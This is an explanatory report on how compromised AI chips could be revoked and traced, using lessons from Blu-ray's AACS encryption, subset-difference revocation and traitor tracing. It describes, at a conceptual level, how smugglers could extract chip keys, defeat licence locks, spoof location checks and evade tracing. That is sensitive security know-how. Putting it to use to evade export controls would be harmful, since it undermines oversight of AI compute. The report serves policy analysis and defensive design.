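# Revoking and tracing compromised AI chips, with lessons from broadcast encryption

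## What it means for an AI chip to be compromised, traced or revoked

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100. The largest models need thousands of these chips, so governments treat them as a point of control. The United States restricts where the most powerful ones may go, but smugglers move some of them anyway. Export rules are hard to enforce after a chip has shipped, so several researchers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes chips that could prove to an outsider what software they run, and that would stop working unless their permission to operate was periodically renewed.

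Such schemes depend on secrets and locks inside hardware on somebody else's premises, and some of them will probably fail. Revoking a particular device or key means deciding to stop trusting it, to stop serving it, or to stop it from operating. Tracing means working out which original device was the source of a leaked key, something made with that key, or a pirate device. Film studios, phone makers and processor makers have dealt with both problems for years, and their experience is the closest thing to evidence about how revocation would go for AI chips.

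### Keys, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic key is a number that lets its holder do something that nobody without it can do. A symmetric key is used for both an operation and its reverse. For example, the sender encrypts a message with the key and the receiver decrypts it with the same key, so both must hold the key and either can leak it. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone, because working out the private key from the public one is computationally infeasible, according to the *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards* from NIST, the US standards agency.

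A key pair makes digital signatures possible. The owner computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the message came from the private key's holder and that nobody has changed it since. Checking a signature requires no secret, which matters a good deal for chips.

A public key does not by itself identify its owner, so a party that others already trust signs a certificate, which is a statement that the key belongs to a given entity. This party is called a certification authority, and for a chip it is usually the manufacturer. Certificates often have an expiry date. If the matching private key leaks before then, the authority can add the certificate to a certificate revocation list, but this affects only people who check the list. The list names unexpired certificates that are no longer valid.

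A device key is a secret, stored in one device or in a whole batch, that lets a device decrypt data or prove its identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that Nvidia fuses such keys into the H100 during manufacture. A factory can generate a key outside the device and copy it in, but the key can then leak through the factory's equipment or staff. Alternatively, a device can generate its own key and never let the private half out.

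### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. A remote party, called the verifier, checks this statement before deciding whether to trust the device. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual roles. In a typical exchange, the verifier sends the device a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before. A protected part of the device measures the firmware and software, adds the nonce, and signs the report with the device key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with known good values. The nonce shows that the device signed the report after receiving the request, so an old report cannot be reused.

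Often a party other than the verifier acts on the result. In one of their examples, a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device requesting it has passed attestation. In one common arrangement, which they compare to a passport, the verifier gives the device a signed result that the device can store and show to several other parties. That result is a derived credential, meaning something that is produced with a device key but can be used without that key. Another machine may be able to present the result unless the design ties it to one device, and the result may keep working for a while after the verifier has reversed its decision.

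An attestation strictly proves only that someone holding a particular private key signed a particular report after a particular moment. Any further conclusion about the chip depends on the key having stayed inside it and on the part that does the measuring being sound. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks either assumption can forge the evidence.

### Three kinds of compromise

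In cryptography, "compromise" mostly refers to secrets. NIST defines it as the unauthorised disclosure, modification, substitution or use of sensitive data such as keys. The term needs a broader meaning for AI chips, because a chip can escape control even when its secrets remain secure.

One way to compromise a chip is key extraction, in which an attacker reads the device key out of the chip by probing the silicon or by measuring its power use and electromagnetic emissions while it computes. The chip works as before, but the attacker now has a copy of the key and can use it to impersonate the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can defeat a location check that relies on signed replies from the chip. The owner loads the key onto a second chip, leaves that one in a permitted place to answer the check,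 and runs the original anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 holds a private key of this kind and that it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it.

Lock defeat, unlike key extraction, does not require a key to leak. The lock is the circuit or firmware that enforces a rule about use, such as one that counts computation and slows the chip down when its allowance runs out. An attacker can tamper with the counter or get round the slowdown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) illustrates the difference with a lock that only checks signatures. Such a lock needs to store only a public key, so there is no secret on the chip to steal. It can still fail, because an attacker may disable the circuit or go after the private key that the licensing authority uses to sign permissions, which would open every lock that accepts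 its signature. The paper focuses mainly on well-funded non-state groups, such as a clandestine project with a billion dollars, trying to unlock chips covertly and in bulk. The cost of repeating an attack on the next chip therefore matters as much as whether the attack works once.

A diverted chip is genuine and has not been tampered with. Its keys are where they should be and its attestations are true, but it is in a place or with a user that export rules forbid. Attestation can show that a chip is a real H100 running approved firmware, but not who owns it. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office laptops, noting that a company wants only its own healthy laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Cryptography cannot detect diversion without outside information, such as a location measurement or a register of owners. CNAS lists ownership tracking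 among the measures that would be needed to support on-chip mechanisms.

A capable smuggler would combine these methods, diverting the chip and then extracting its key so that another device can respond to location checks in the chip's place.

### Three effects of revocation

The mildest effect of revocation is loss of trust. The manufacturer lists the chip's certificate as revoked, and verifiers then reject the chip's reports. The chip still computes, so its owner suffers only to the extent that they need others to trust its reports, as a cloud company does when its customers demand proof that their data is protected.

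Forward-only revocation goes further by withholding new keys, firmware and licences from the device. The device can still use everything it could use before, so the effect depends on how quickly its existing keys, firmware and licences stop being useful.

A chip can also be shut down, meaning that it stops or runs very slowly. A direct command could do this, but most proposals use an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and without which the chip will not run properly. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. With an operating licence, forward-only revocation becomes shutdown within at most one licence period. Companies already sell attestation for data-centre GPUs, but Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, so shutdown is largely a proposal for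 now.

These effects do not line up neatly with the kinds of compromise.

| | Key extracted | Lock defeated | Intact chip diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers stop trusting the chip | Helps: forged reports fail wherever verifiers check, but the original chip loses trust too | Helps only if the user needs a verifier's approval | Helps only if the user needs a verifier's approval |
| No new keys, software or licences | Helps with later material; whatever the key has already opened stays open | Refusing a licence does nothing; refusing other updates may hurt slowly | Hurts slowly, or within one licence period if the chip needs a licence |
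| The chip stops computing | Stops the original chip, not the copies of its key | Fails if the stop depends on the broken lock | Works, if the maker built in a lock |

A licence is a signed message. A circuit on the chip checks the signature and lets the rest of the chip run while the licence is valid. If someone disables that circuit, or freezes the counter that feeds it, the chip runs without a valid licence, and the licensing authority can no longer stop it by refusing to issue one. A firmware update might repair the fault, but the owner has no reason to install it. CNAS proposes a security module that would block any chip with outdated firmware, but this closes the gap only while the module itself is secure.

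Someone who extracts a chip's key can copy it to any computer, so shutting down the chip does nothing to the copies. Distrusting the key works against the copies, but the original chip also loses trust, even though its current owner may have had nothing to do with the theft. If a whole batch shares the key, the entire batch loses trust. A legitimate chip that stops working or loses trust in this way is called a stranded chip.

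### Broadcast encryption and the stateless receiver

The most developed theory of forward-only revocation comes from broadcasting. Fiat and Naor's *Broadcast Encryption* (1993) studies how a central station can send a secret to any chosen set of receivers without much extra transmission, while keeping it from the others even if a limited number of them pool their keys. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which receivers are stateless, meaning that their keys are fixed from the start and they keep no record of earlier transmissions. Its example is a disc player, which receives transmissions only as discs. Nobody can notify such a player that another has been compromised, so every new disc must carry the revocation information. In the paper's method, each player holds keys for many overlapping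 groups of players. The sender picks groups that together contain every unrevoked player and no revoked one, and encrypts the disc's key once for each group. A revoked player can't decrypt any of these entries. In the better of the paper's two schemes, revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries, however many players exist. Blu-ray encryption builds on that idea.

### How AI chips differ from disc players

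Disc players are cheap consumer goods, and no manufacturer could list all the households that own them. AI chips are fewer and far more expensive. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They are still numerous, though. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips from a single family, Google's TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months.

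The high price of AI chips makes individual keys, registers and even physical inspections affordable, as they never were for a living-room appliance. It also gives an attacker more reason to spend money on breaking a chip, and it makes mistakes expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that if the security features in AI chips prove to be flawed, fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips.

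Ownership is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports, from Nvidia's disclosures, that Nvidia's top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A manufacturer or regulator that doubts a chip in one of those fleets can write to the owner, ask for an inspection or threaten to end a contract, which a studio could not do with a player in someone's home. But most smuggled chips are not in those fleets, so the owners who are easiest to reach probably have the chips that least need revoking.

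A data-centre chip does not have to be a stateless receiver, because it can take new keys and firmware over a network. However, O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading developers want to cut their clusters off from outside networks for security. That would make those chips more like stateless disc players.

The difference that I would expect to matter most, if one were choosing which lessons to carry over, is economic.

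Publishers can revoke a pirate disc player by encrypting new discs so that it cannot play them, which gradually makes the player worthless. Withholding new keys and updates from an AI chip is less effective, because the chip can still train models without them unless its maker built in a licence that expires and a lock that the chip's holder cannot bypass.

### What to ask of each case

The same three questions apply to a Blu-ray player, a phone and a GPU. The first is whether the leaked key belongs to one device, a batch or the authority itself, which determines how many devices the leak affects. The second is how anyone would notice the leak. Some thieves publish the key, but a careful one uses it quietly, and an unnoticed leak never leads to a revocation. The third is what the holder can pass on. Sharing the device key itself may expose the source, while sharing a derived credential can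 give others much of the benefit with no obvious trace of the device behind it.

Revocation may take effect with the next disc, at a verifier's next fetch of a list, or at the end of a licence period. Until then, the compromised device keeps working.

A manufacturer, a regulator or several governments acting jointly may hold the power to revoke chips. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because whoever can disable chips has leverage that many states will find unacceptable. Revocation can harm the thief or smuggler, but also a hospital, a university or a cloud customer whose chip shares a key with the compromised one.

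## Blu-ray players: revoking a device by leaving it out of new discs

Blu-ray discs are encrypted with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Eight companies, including Sony, Intel, Disney and Warner Bros., are named on its specification, and a licensing body called AACS LA issues the keys. Since a typical disc player is a stateless receiver, AACS LA can revoke one only by changing what studios put on new discs.

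### How a disc shuts out a player

AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012) describes how a player decrypts a disc. Each player leaves the factory with a set of secret device keys, and each disc carries a list of entries called a Media Key Block. Every entry contains the same secret, the media key, encrypted under a different processing key. The player computes one of those processing keys from its device keys and decrypts the matching entry. It then uses the media key and an identifier stored on the disc to recover the title key, which decrypts the film.

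To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new block in which no entry matches that player's keys. The manufacturer decides what the player does when it cannot open any entry, and the specification suggests showing a diagnostic code for a service technician. A pirate gains nothing by removing the revocation information, because the block that excludes the player is also the only source of the media key.

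Keeping the block short is difficult. AACS identifies players by 31-bit numbers, which allows for about 2.1 billion players. One 16-byte entry for each would need 34 GB, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold. AACS therefore uses the subset-difference method, the better of the two schemes that Naor and colleagues published in 2001.

### The method on a tree of eight players

Imagine eight players as the bottom row of a tree. The tree exists only on paper, as a way of organising keys.

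```
               A
           /       \
         B           C
       /   \       /   \
      D     E     F     G
     / \   / \   / \   / \
    1   2 3   4 5   6 7   8
```

Each group the method serves contains every player below some point in the tree, except those below a second, lower point. "A minus 3" means everyone except player 3, and "B minus 3" means players 1, 2 and 4. Each group has its own key, and each entry in the block serves one group.

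If only player 3's keys have leaked, a single entry for "A minus 3" is enough. A simpler method that used only whole branches of the tree would need three entries, one each for D, player 4 and C.

With two revoked players, the authority works up the tree to the lowest point that has both of them beneath it. For each of the two branches below that point, it adds an entry covering every player except the revoked one, unless the revoked player is alone in the branch. If the point is not the top of the tree, one more entry covers all the players that are not beneath it.

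| Revoked players | Entries in the block | Players each entry serves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A minus 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 and 4 | A minus E | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 and 6 | B minus 3; C minus 6 | 1, 2, 4; then 5, 7, 8 |
| 1 and 3 | D minus 1; E minus 3; A minus B | 2; then 4; then 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The last row is the worst case for two players. *Subset-Difference based Key Management for Secure Multicast* (Lotspiech, Naor and Naor, 2001) explains why revoking *r* players never takes more than 2*r* − 1 entries. Each round merges two revoked points into one and adds at most two entries, so *r* − 1 rounds add at most 2*r* − 2. A final step may add one more.

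Real blocks are usually shorter. For players revoked at random, Naor and colleagues prove that the average is at most 1.38*r* entries, and their simulations give about 1.25*r*. AACS LA gives 1.28*r*. Revoking neighbouring players takes even fewer entries, as the second row of the table shows, so a manufacturer's entire range can be revoked with a single entry if its players fill one branch.

### Why a revoked player cannot compute the key

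Player 1 belongs to 17 of these groups, counting the group of all eight. The number of groups each player belongs to grows in proportion to the number of players, so storing a separate key for each group would soon become impractical. Naor and colleagues avoid this by having players compute most of their keys instead of storing them.

The authority picks a random number, called a label, for each branching point. A pseudo-random generator, a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the input, turns that label into three new numbers. Two become the labels of the left-hand and right-hand points below, and the third is a group key. Repeating the step gives a label and a key for every point further down. The calculation only runs downwards, so a label doesn't help anyone find the labels above or beside it. Each branching point starts a separate calculation, with fresh labels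 for everything beneath it.

The key for the group "A minus 3", for example, sits at position 3 in the calculation that starts from A. The path from A to player 6 runs through C and F, and player 6 holds the labels of the points just off that path: B, G and 5. From B's label it can compute E's label, then the label at position 3, and then the key. Player 3's path runs through B and E, so it holds the labels of C, D and 4, none of which leads to position 3. Every player except player 3 can compute the key, so the authority revokes player 3 by encrypting with it.

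Pooling keys doesn't help revoked players either. Suppose the authority has revoked players 3 and 6 with entries for "B minus 3" and "C minus 6". Player 6 holds no labels from the calculation that starts at B, and player 3 holds none from the one that starts at C, so neither can supply the labels the other lacks.

In a system of eight players, each player stores one label from the branching point just above it, two from the next one up and three from the top, plus one key for the case where no player has been revoked. These seven values cover all 17 groups the player belongs to. With *N* players, each stores ½log²*N* + ½log *N* + 1 values, using base-2 logarithms. In AACS the generator is built from the standard cipher AES, so a player needs no unusual circuitry.

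### The same sums for AI chips

Suppose an authority covered 2²⁴ AI chips, or about 16.8 million. Each chip would store 301 keys of 16 bytes each, or less than 5 kB in total. Without computing keys from labels, each chip would have to store about 67 million keys. To read a message, a chip would run the generator at most 24 times and decrypt one entry.

Revoking 10,000 of these chips would take at most 19,999 entries, or about 320 kB of encrypted keys. AACS uses another 5 bytes per entry to identify the group, which would bring the total to 420 kB. If the revoked chips were scattered at random, about 12,500 entries would be enough. Even a million revocations would need at most 42 MB, compared with 200 GB for a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

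Message size is clearly not the obstacle. There are so few AI chips that an authority could do without the space-saving method and write a 16-byte entry for every chip it still trusted, which would take 268 MB. A developer sending a model to one customer with 10,000 chips would need 160 kB. Saving space mattered more for discs. Naor and colleagues calculate that the 3 MB reserved for the block on a DVD-Audio disc allowed about 10,000 revocations under the method then in use and would allow 250,000 under theirs.

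The subset-difference method has a different drawback, which would probably matter more to a chip maker. In AACS the licensing body generates every device's keys, so a thief who stole its master secrets could compute all of them. A chip that generates its own private key avoids that risk, but it can't use the standard subset-difference scheme, because a central authority has to supply the scheme's labels. Naor and colleagues also sketch a public-key version, which lets someone other than the authority encrypt, but the file of public keys becomes large. With only a few million chips, encrypting separately to each chip's own public key may well be more sensible.

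They also point out a loophole that applies to any stored file. Someone with a revoked device can save messages it cannot read, then open them after obtaining a newer device. They propose treating all keys not yet issued as revoked, which adds at most log *N* revocations, or 24 for the chips here. A buyer of smuggled chips could then not save encrypted model files and open them later with newer chips. But honest buyers of the newer chips would also need new copies of older files.

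### What happened when keys leaked in 2007

At the end of 2006, the first attackers extracted title keys, each of which decrypts a single film. In February 2007, a member of the video forum Doom9, writing as Arnezami, published a processing key. The blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy reported that this key could apparently decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market. A processing key should decrypt only discs that have an entry for the matching group, but all the discs on sale used the same set of processing keys. A player's device keys appeared online later that month.

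The weak points were programs that played discs on a PC, notably Corel's WinDVD. Such a program has to keep its keys on a machine that the attacker fully controls. All copies of a program also usually shared one set of keys, as the AACS rules allowed, so nobody could revoke the attacker's copy alone. Revoking the keys immediately would have stopped every customer's copy from playing new discs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) judged this too much collateral damage and described what AACS LA did instead. Manufacturers first issued free updates containing new keys, and new discs shut out the old keys only afterwards.

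New keys were quick to produce, but an attacker who had found the old keys could have found new ones in the same place. The manufacturers therefore also had to restructure the software, which took months. *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007) quotes Richard Doherty, a Microsoft director who worked with AACS LA, as saying that AACS LA had the technical means to revoke "overnight". He added that the licence generally gave manufacturers 90 days to repair their products and get patches to users.

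Corel released its update on 6 April 2007. Duncan reports in *Corel Mandates WinDVD Update* that WinDVD 8 users had to install a new version of the program and get new firmware for their disc drives from the drive or PC maker. Corel warned that users who didn't update would be unable to play protected discs, including those they already owned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, passed on a complaint by Jon Healey of the *Los Angeles Times* that revoking software is "a blunt instrument". The revocation affected everyone who used the program, whether or not they had ever copied a film.

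According to *HD DVD, Blu-ray protection in question after attacks*, a news report from April, discs issued after 23 April were expected to reject the old software. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) dates the first such discs to 22 May, about three months after the player keys leaked. Customers who obtained early copies confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked on them.

By then the new discs could already be copied. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported on 17 May that SlySoft, an Antigua company that sold disc-copying software, had updated its AnyDVD program to handle them. The program already worked on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy. According to Princeton CITP's reconstruction, SlySoft had extracted a key from a different player, kept it secret, and switched to it once AACS LA had revoked all the others. AACS LA could identify the player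 and revoke that key too, but it had to give another 90 days' notice first. Even without the notice period, mastering and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks.

Michael Ayers, who chaired AACS LA's business group, insisted that these were attacks on individual players and not on AACS itself. He had a point, since the subset-difference method worked as its designers had promised and nobody had broken the mathematics. But studios needed a period after a film's release in which nobody could copy the disc, and the first revocation didn't give them one. A competent attacker could stay ahead by holding one spare key. CCC's *AACS*, the slides of an EFF talk at a hackers' congress later that year, reported that SlySoft was still breaking new blocks faster than AACS LA could issue them.

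Separate keys would have let AACS LA act sooner, since it would have had no innocent users to protect. Hardware players did have separate keys, and CDRinfo quotes Ayers as saying that AACS LA could revoke one player without affecting any other. But two players of the same model usually share the same flaws. An attacker who has learned how to extract the keys from one can buy a second and do it again, and AACS LA then has to choose between revoking keys one at a time and revoking the whole model.

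AACS also limits the value of a key stolen from a hardware player. Most standalone players compute only an intermediate value from the block, which they must combine with a second piece of data on the disc to get the media key. According to CCC, PC drives do not read that second piece, so a key taken from a standalone player is of little direct use in a copying program. A chip maker could similarly make a device key useless without something that only the real hardware can supply, though an attacker who had already opened the chip might well find that too.

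For AI chips, the delay would have different causes. A developer would have no discs to press and could encrypt a model's next download to a new list of chips within hours, but finding the leak and deciding to act on it would still take time. If a batch of chips shared a key fixed in silicon, the honest owners could not regain access by downloading a new key, as WinDVD users did. Replacing the key through a software update is risky, because someone who had extracted the old key might be able to read the update and take the new key from it.

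On the other hand, a new key would cost the attacker more with AI chips. SlySoft could take keys from one cheap player after another, but an attacker who needed another AI chip's key would have to buy and open another expensive chip.

### Why old discs stayed readable

Princeton CITP's *AACS* notes that the data on old discs "doesn't magically change". The block on a film from 2006 will always contain an entry that the leaked keys can open, so revocation was forward-only, and anyone who had those keys could keep decrypting every film issued before it. Each new leak also opened the entire back catalogue again, including discs that studios had made to shut out the previous leak.

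Playback on PCs was a partial exception. A PC's disc drive checks the player program before giving it the disc's identifier, and refuses any program on a signed list of revoked ones. New discs carry the latest list, which the drive copies into permanent memory and keeps after the disc is removed. This memory is at least 32 kB, enough for about 4,000 entries. A user in the Doom9 thread *WinDVD new keys*, begun by jmac698 (2007), pointed out that if AACS LA put the old WinDVD on that list, a customer who inserted one new disc could no longer play old discs either. Corel's warning about existing collections fits this, although its notice did not mention the list.

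That second kind of revocation was easier to defeat. In April 2007 hackers showed that they could use the HD DVD drive sold for Microsoft's Xbox 360 to read the identifier without passing the drive's check. In the comments, readers of Princeton CITP distinguished "explicit" from "implicit" revocation. Explicit revocation forbids a device to do something that it could still do, so it depends on hardware to enforce the ban. Implicit revocation withholds an ingredient that the device needs, so there is no ban to enforce. Modified drives got past explicit revocation but could not replace the device keys needed for a new disc.

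An operating licence for an AI chip would be explicit in this sense, because the chip already has everything it needs to compute and only a lock prevents it from doing so. Encrypting new material so that a revoked chip cannot read it would be implicit.

### What a revoked AI chip would lose

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes giving GPUs unique cryptographic identities, so that a developer could encrypt model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for specific GPUs or groups of them. The proposal is meant to protect the weights from theft, but the same method could be used to penalize a chip by leaving it out when new models and firmware are encrypted, as a revoked Blu-ray player is left out of new discs. How well this would work is inferred from how people use the two products, not from any case in which a chip was revoked this way.

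A disc player is useless without discs made by somebody else, but a revoked AI chip can still train models. Its owner can also run models with publicly available weights, including any future ones that the chip's software supports.

The loss would mainly affect buyers who want to run a protected commercial model on their own chips. These are more likely to be banks or hospitals than a smuggler's customers, who would seldom have been offered the weights. Encryption also protects the weights only until one trusted chip leaks them. After that, the unencrypted file runs on any hardware, including revoked chips.

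Withholding firmware and driver updates would affect more owners, but slowly. The chip would still run its existing software at the same speed, but the owner would miss bug fixes, security fixes, support for newer programs and later speed improvements. A group running an isolated cluster may be content to leave its software unchanged for long periods anyway.

Suppose that updates would have made the chip 10% faster each year, a guess meant to be generous, and that its maker stops updating it on the first day of a four-year working life. The revoked chip would do about 18% less work over those four years than an updated one. A buyer who can't get chips legally would probably accept that and ask for a discount. If the chip instead needed a 90-day operating licence, and nobody broke the lock, it would lose more than nine-tenths of its work.

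Revocation could do more damage if the revoked chip had to work with others, as chips running large models do. A maker could copy the method AACS used with disc drives and include a signed list of revoked chips in each new software release. Updated chips would not exchange data with any chip on the list, so a listed smuggled chip would be cut off from the rest of an up-to-date cluster. But this is explicit revocation again, and it would do nothing in a cluster made up entirely of smuggled chips whose owner never installs the update. An owner who could modify the other chips' firmware could also remove the check, much as hackers got round the one in the Xbox drive.

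## Blu-ray players: tracing a leak when only derived keys are shared

AACS LA must identify a compromised player before it can stop that player from decrypting new discs. How it does this depends on what the attacker shares. *Renewable Traitor Tracing* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2007) describes two situations. In the first, the attacker puts stolen device keys into a pirate player or a copying program, and investigators can obtain a copy. In the second, called the anonymous attack, the attacker keeps the device keys private and shares only the keys to particular films, or the decrypted films.

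### Testing a pirate player

Investigators can find the source of a pirate player's keys without taking the player apart. Naor and colleagues show how to do this by giving the player specially made discs and checking whether it plays them. In a test disc's Media Key Block, some entries contain a random number instead of the media key, so only players that rely on the other entries can play the disc.

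Suppose a pirate player contains the keys of player 6, one of the eight players in the earlier tree.

| Test | Players given the real key | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Does not play | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | Plays | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 5 | Does not play | 6 |

If each test halved the number of suspects, 31 tests would be enough for all of AACS's 2.1 billion player numbers. Some groups in the subset-difference method split only into one third and two thirds, which raises the maximum to about 53 tests.

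A pirate player with keys from several sources is harder to test because it can decrypt several entries, detect that they disagree, and stop playing. Investigators therefore replace the real entries with random numbers one at a time until none are real. If the block has *m* entries, and the player works with probability *p* when all of them are real and fails when none are, at least one replacement must lower that probability by *p*/*m* or more. A device without a key for that entry could not have detected the change, so at least one source must be in the group that the entry serves. The investigators then split that group in two and repeat the test.

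Tracing works only if the testers can reset the pirate player after each test. Otherwise, the player could detect a test and lock itself permanently. Copying programs avoid this problem because they are easy to restart. The search may also end without identifying whose keys leaked, if it reaches an arrangement of groups that the pirate player can't read. AACS LA can then use that arrangement on new discs, which the pirate player won't be able to play but legitimate players will.

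The number of tests rises steeply with the number of sources. *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2009) gives figures of 60,000 tests for a pirate player with keys from 10 sources and 100 million for one with keys from 100. It suggests that 100 million tests would take 15 years at a minute each, but 100 million minutes is about 190 years.

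### Marking keys and films

In an anonymous attack, investigators have no device to test. A film's title key and the decrypted film are the same whichever player they came from.

The processing key that Arnezami published in 2007 revealed slightly more about its source. Each player could compute exactly one of the 512 processing keys that all discs shared at the time, so the leak narrowed the source to about 0.2% of possible players, as Princeton CITP explained. If AACS LA had varied the keys from disc to disc, Arnezami would have had to publish many more, and each would have narrowed the search further.

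AACS also has a mechanism, designed for anonymous attacks, that makes the film itself differ slightly between players. Every disc carries several variants of a few short scenes, each encrypted with a different key, and each player can decrypt only one variant of each scene. According to slides published by CCC, the variants might differ by a twinkle in a character's eye or a slight change in camera angle. Pressing a different disc for every customer would cost too much. Having each player add its own mark wouldn't work either because, as Jin and Lotspiech point out, an illegal copy usually means that somebody has already broken the player.

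A pirated copy then contains the variants that its source player could decrypt. A scene with eight variants rules out about seven-eighths of the suspects. Publishing the keys instead of the film doesn't help the attacker, since the keys differ too. Princeton CITP noted that attackers might remove a mark from a picture, but could not alter a key without making part of the film unreadable.

Disc space limits the number of variants. In Jin and Lotspiech's example, a film has 15 marked scenes of two seconds each, with 16 variants of every scene. The 15 extra variants of each scene add 450 seconds of video, which was within the studios' limit. These variants could make 16¹⁵ different versions of the film, but the scheme uses only 256 of them, chosen so that any two differ in at least 14 of the 15 scenes. The large differences make it easier to recognise a copy spliced together from two versions.

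One film has only 256 versions, too few to identify a single player among a billion, so AACS spreads the mark over a series of films. Each player leaves the factory with 255 extra keys, called sequence keys, one for each film in the series. Each key opens one of the 256 versions of its film, and any two players receive the same version of at most three films.

### How many leaks it takes

In *Traitor Tracing for Anonymous Attack in Content Protection*, Jin works out how many leaked film copies or keys investigators would need to trace a leak in a system with a billion players. Each must come from a different film, because a player always decrypts the same version of any one film.

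| Films leaked | What investigators know |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 4 million players could be the source |
| 2 | About 15,000 could be |
| 3 | About 60 could be |
| 4 | Only one could be, if a single player was responsible |
| 9 | Any pair of players that could be responsible includes the guilty one |

Four leaks are enough to identify the player only if the attacker used just one, because millions of pairs of players could have produced the same four versions. Nine leaks rule out innocent pairs, since an innocent player matches the guilty one on at most three films, and two innocent players match it on at most six. Three innocent players could still account for all nine, but the chance that three random players would do so is about 2 in 10¹⁸. Investigators don't know how many attackers they face, so they can only estimate the probability that a suspect is guilty.

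Attackers who collude can also mix variants from their players. AACS assumes that they can use only variants they actually hold. This is clearly true of keys, since nobody can combine two random keys into a third that works. But mixing still leaves less evidence against each of them. Suppose four colluders leak 20 films, five from each colluder's player. About 15 innocent players will also match five or more of the leaks by chance, so investigators can't accuse anyone on that basis.

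Jin's solution is to look for a group of players that together explains all the leaks. In this example, the chance that any four innocent players could do so is only about 4%. Jin estimates that this method can identify all nine colluders in a group of nine from 56 leaks, with a false-positive rate of 0.0001%. The older method, which accuses the best-matching player, needs 256 leaks to identify just one with certainty. The CCC slides warned that a large enough group of colluders might be able to frame innocent users, and noted that AACS LA kept its tracing algorithm secret. A player's owner would therefore have struggled to challenge an accusation.

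### Tracing again after a revocation

Once AACS LA has identified a player, it has to revoke the player's sequence keys as well as its device keys. Otherwise the attacker could buy another player and combine its device keys with the old sequence keys, and new leaks would still be traced to the player already revoked. But about 4 million players in a billion share each sequence key, so AACS LA can't simply revoke the keys one by one.

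Instead, the player tries several keys in turn on a second block on the disc. The block's entries form columns, and a player has one key for each column. If no revoked player has the same key for the first column, the player gets what it needs to decrypt its variants. Otherwise, it gets only a link to the next column, where it tries its next key. An innocent player soon reaches a column where its key hasn't been revoked, but a revoked player never does.

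With *m* versions of each key, *r* revoked players and *c* columns, the chance that an innocent player's key is revoked in every column is (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*r*)^*c*. For 4,096 versions and 100 revoked players scattered at random, four columns keep this chance below one in a million. Revoking players of a single model takes more columns, because in Jin and Lotspiech's design they share only 64 versions of each key. Revoking about 40 of them takes 18 columns.

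Each extra column makes tracing harder. An attacker with both revoked and unrevoked keys can choose which column to use, and the same variant may be available from any of them, so AACS LA can no longer tell which key produced a leaked variant. AACS LA can prevent this by giving every column its own variants, but dividing 256 variants among 18 columns leaves only about 14 in each. Each leak then rules out fewer suspects, and as more columns are added, tracing eventually stops working. In their 2009 paper, Jin and Lotspiech put the limit at about 40 revocations for typical settings.

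That paper proposes using one set of keys for both jobs. Players in different branches of the subset-difference tree get different media keys, and each media key opens a different version of the film. A leak points to a branch, and later discs split that branch into smaller ones. Investigators can also test a pirate player with the same discs and see which of about 1,000 versions it plays, instead of only whether it plays. In a simulation, tracing 100 sources took about 600 tests instead of 100 million. Jin and Lotspiech report that AACS adopted the design in its final specification, though AACS LA's *AACS Spec Prerecorded Final 0.953* (2019) still has a chapter on the older sequence key block.

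### Whether studios used it

In early 2007, Princeton CITP reported that none of the discs it had seen used sequence keys, and could not explain why AACS LA had designed the mechanism but not used it. One reader suggested that tracing was pointless while all the hackers used the same two software players.

The most detailed public account of what happened later comes from the developer of MakeMKV, a disc-copying program, who posts on its forum as "mike admin". The developer writes in the thread *AACS versions and revisions* that no ordinary Blu-ray disc ever used the variant mechanism. An equivalent called AACS 2.1 first appeared on the Ultra HD discs of *Fury* and *The Patriot* on 22 May 2018. The developer explains in another thread, *Attention. Ver 2.1 protection out*, that these discs contain two variants of each marked segment, which combine to give 65,536 versions of each film.

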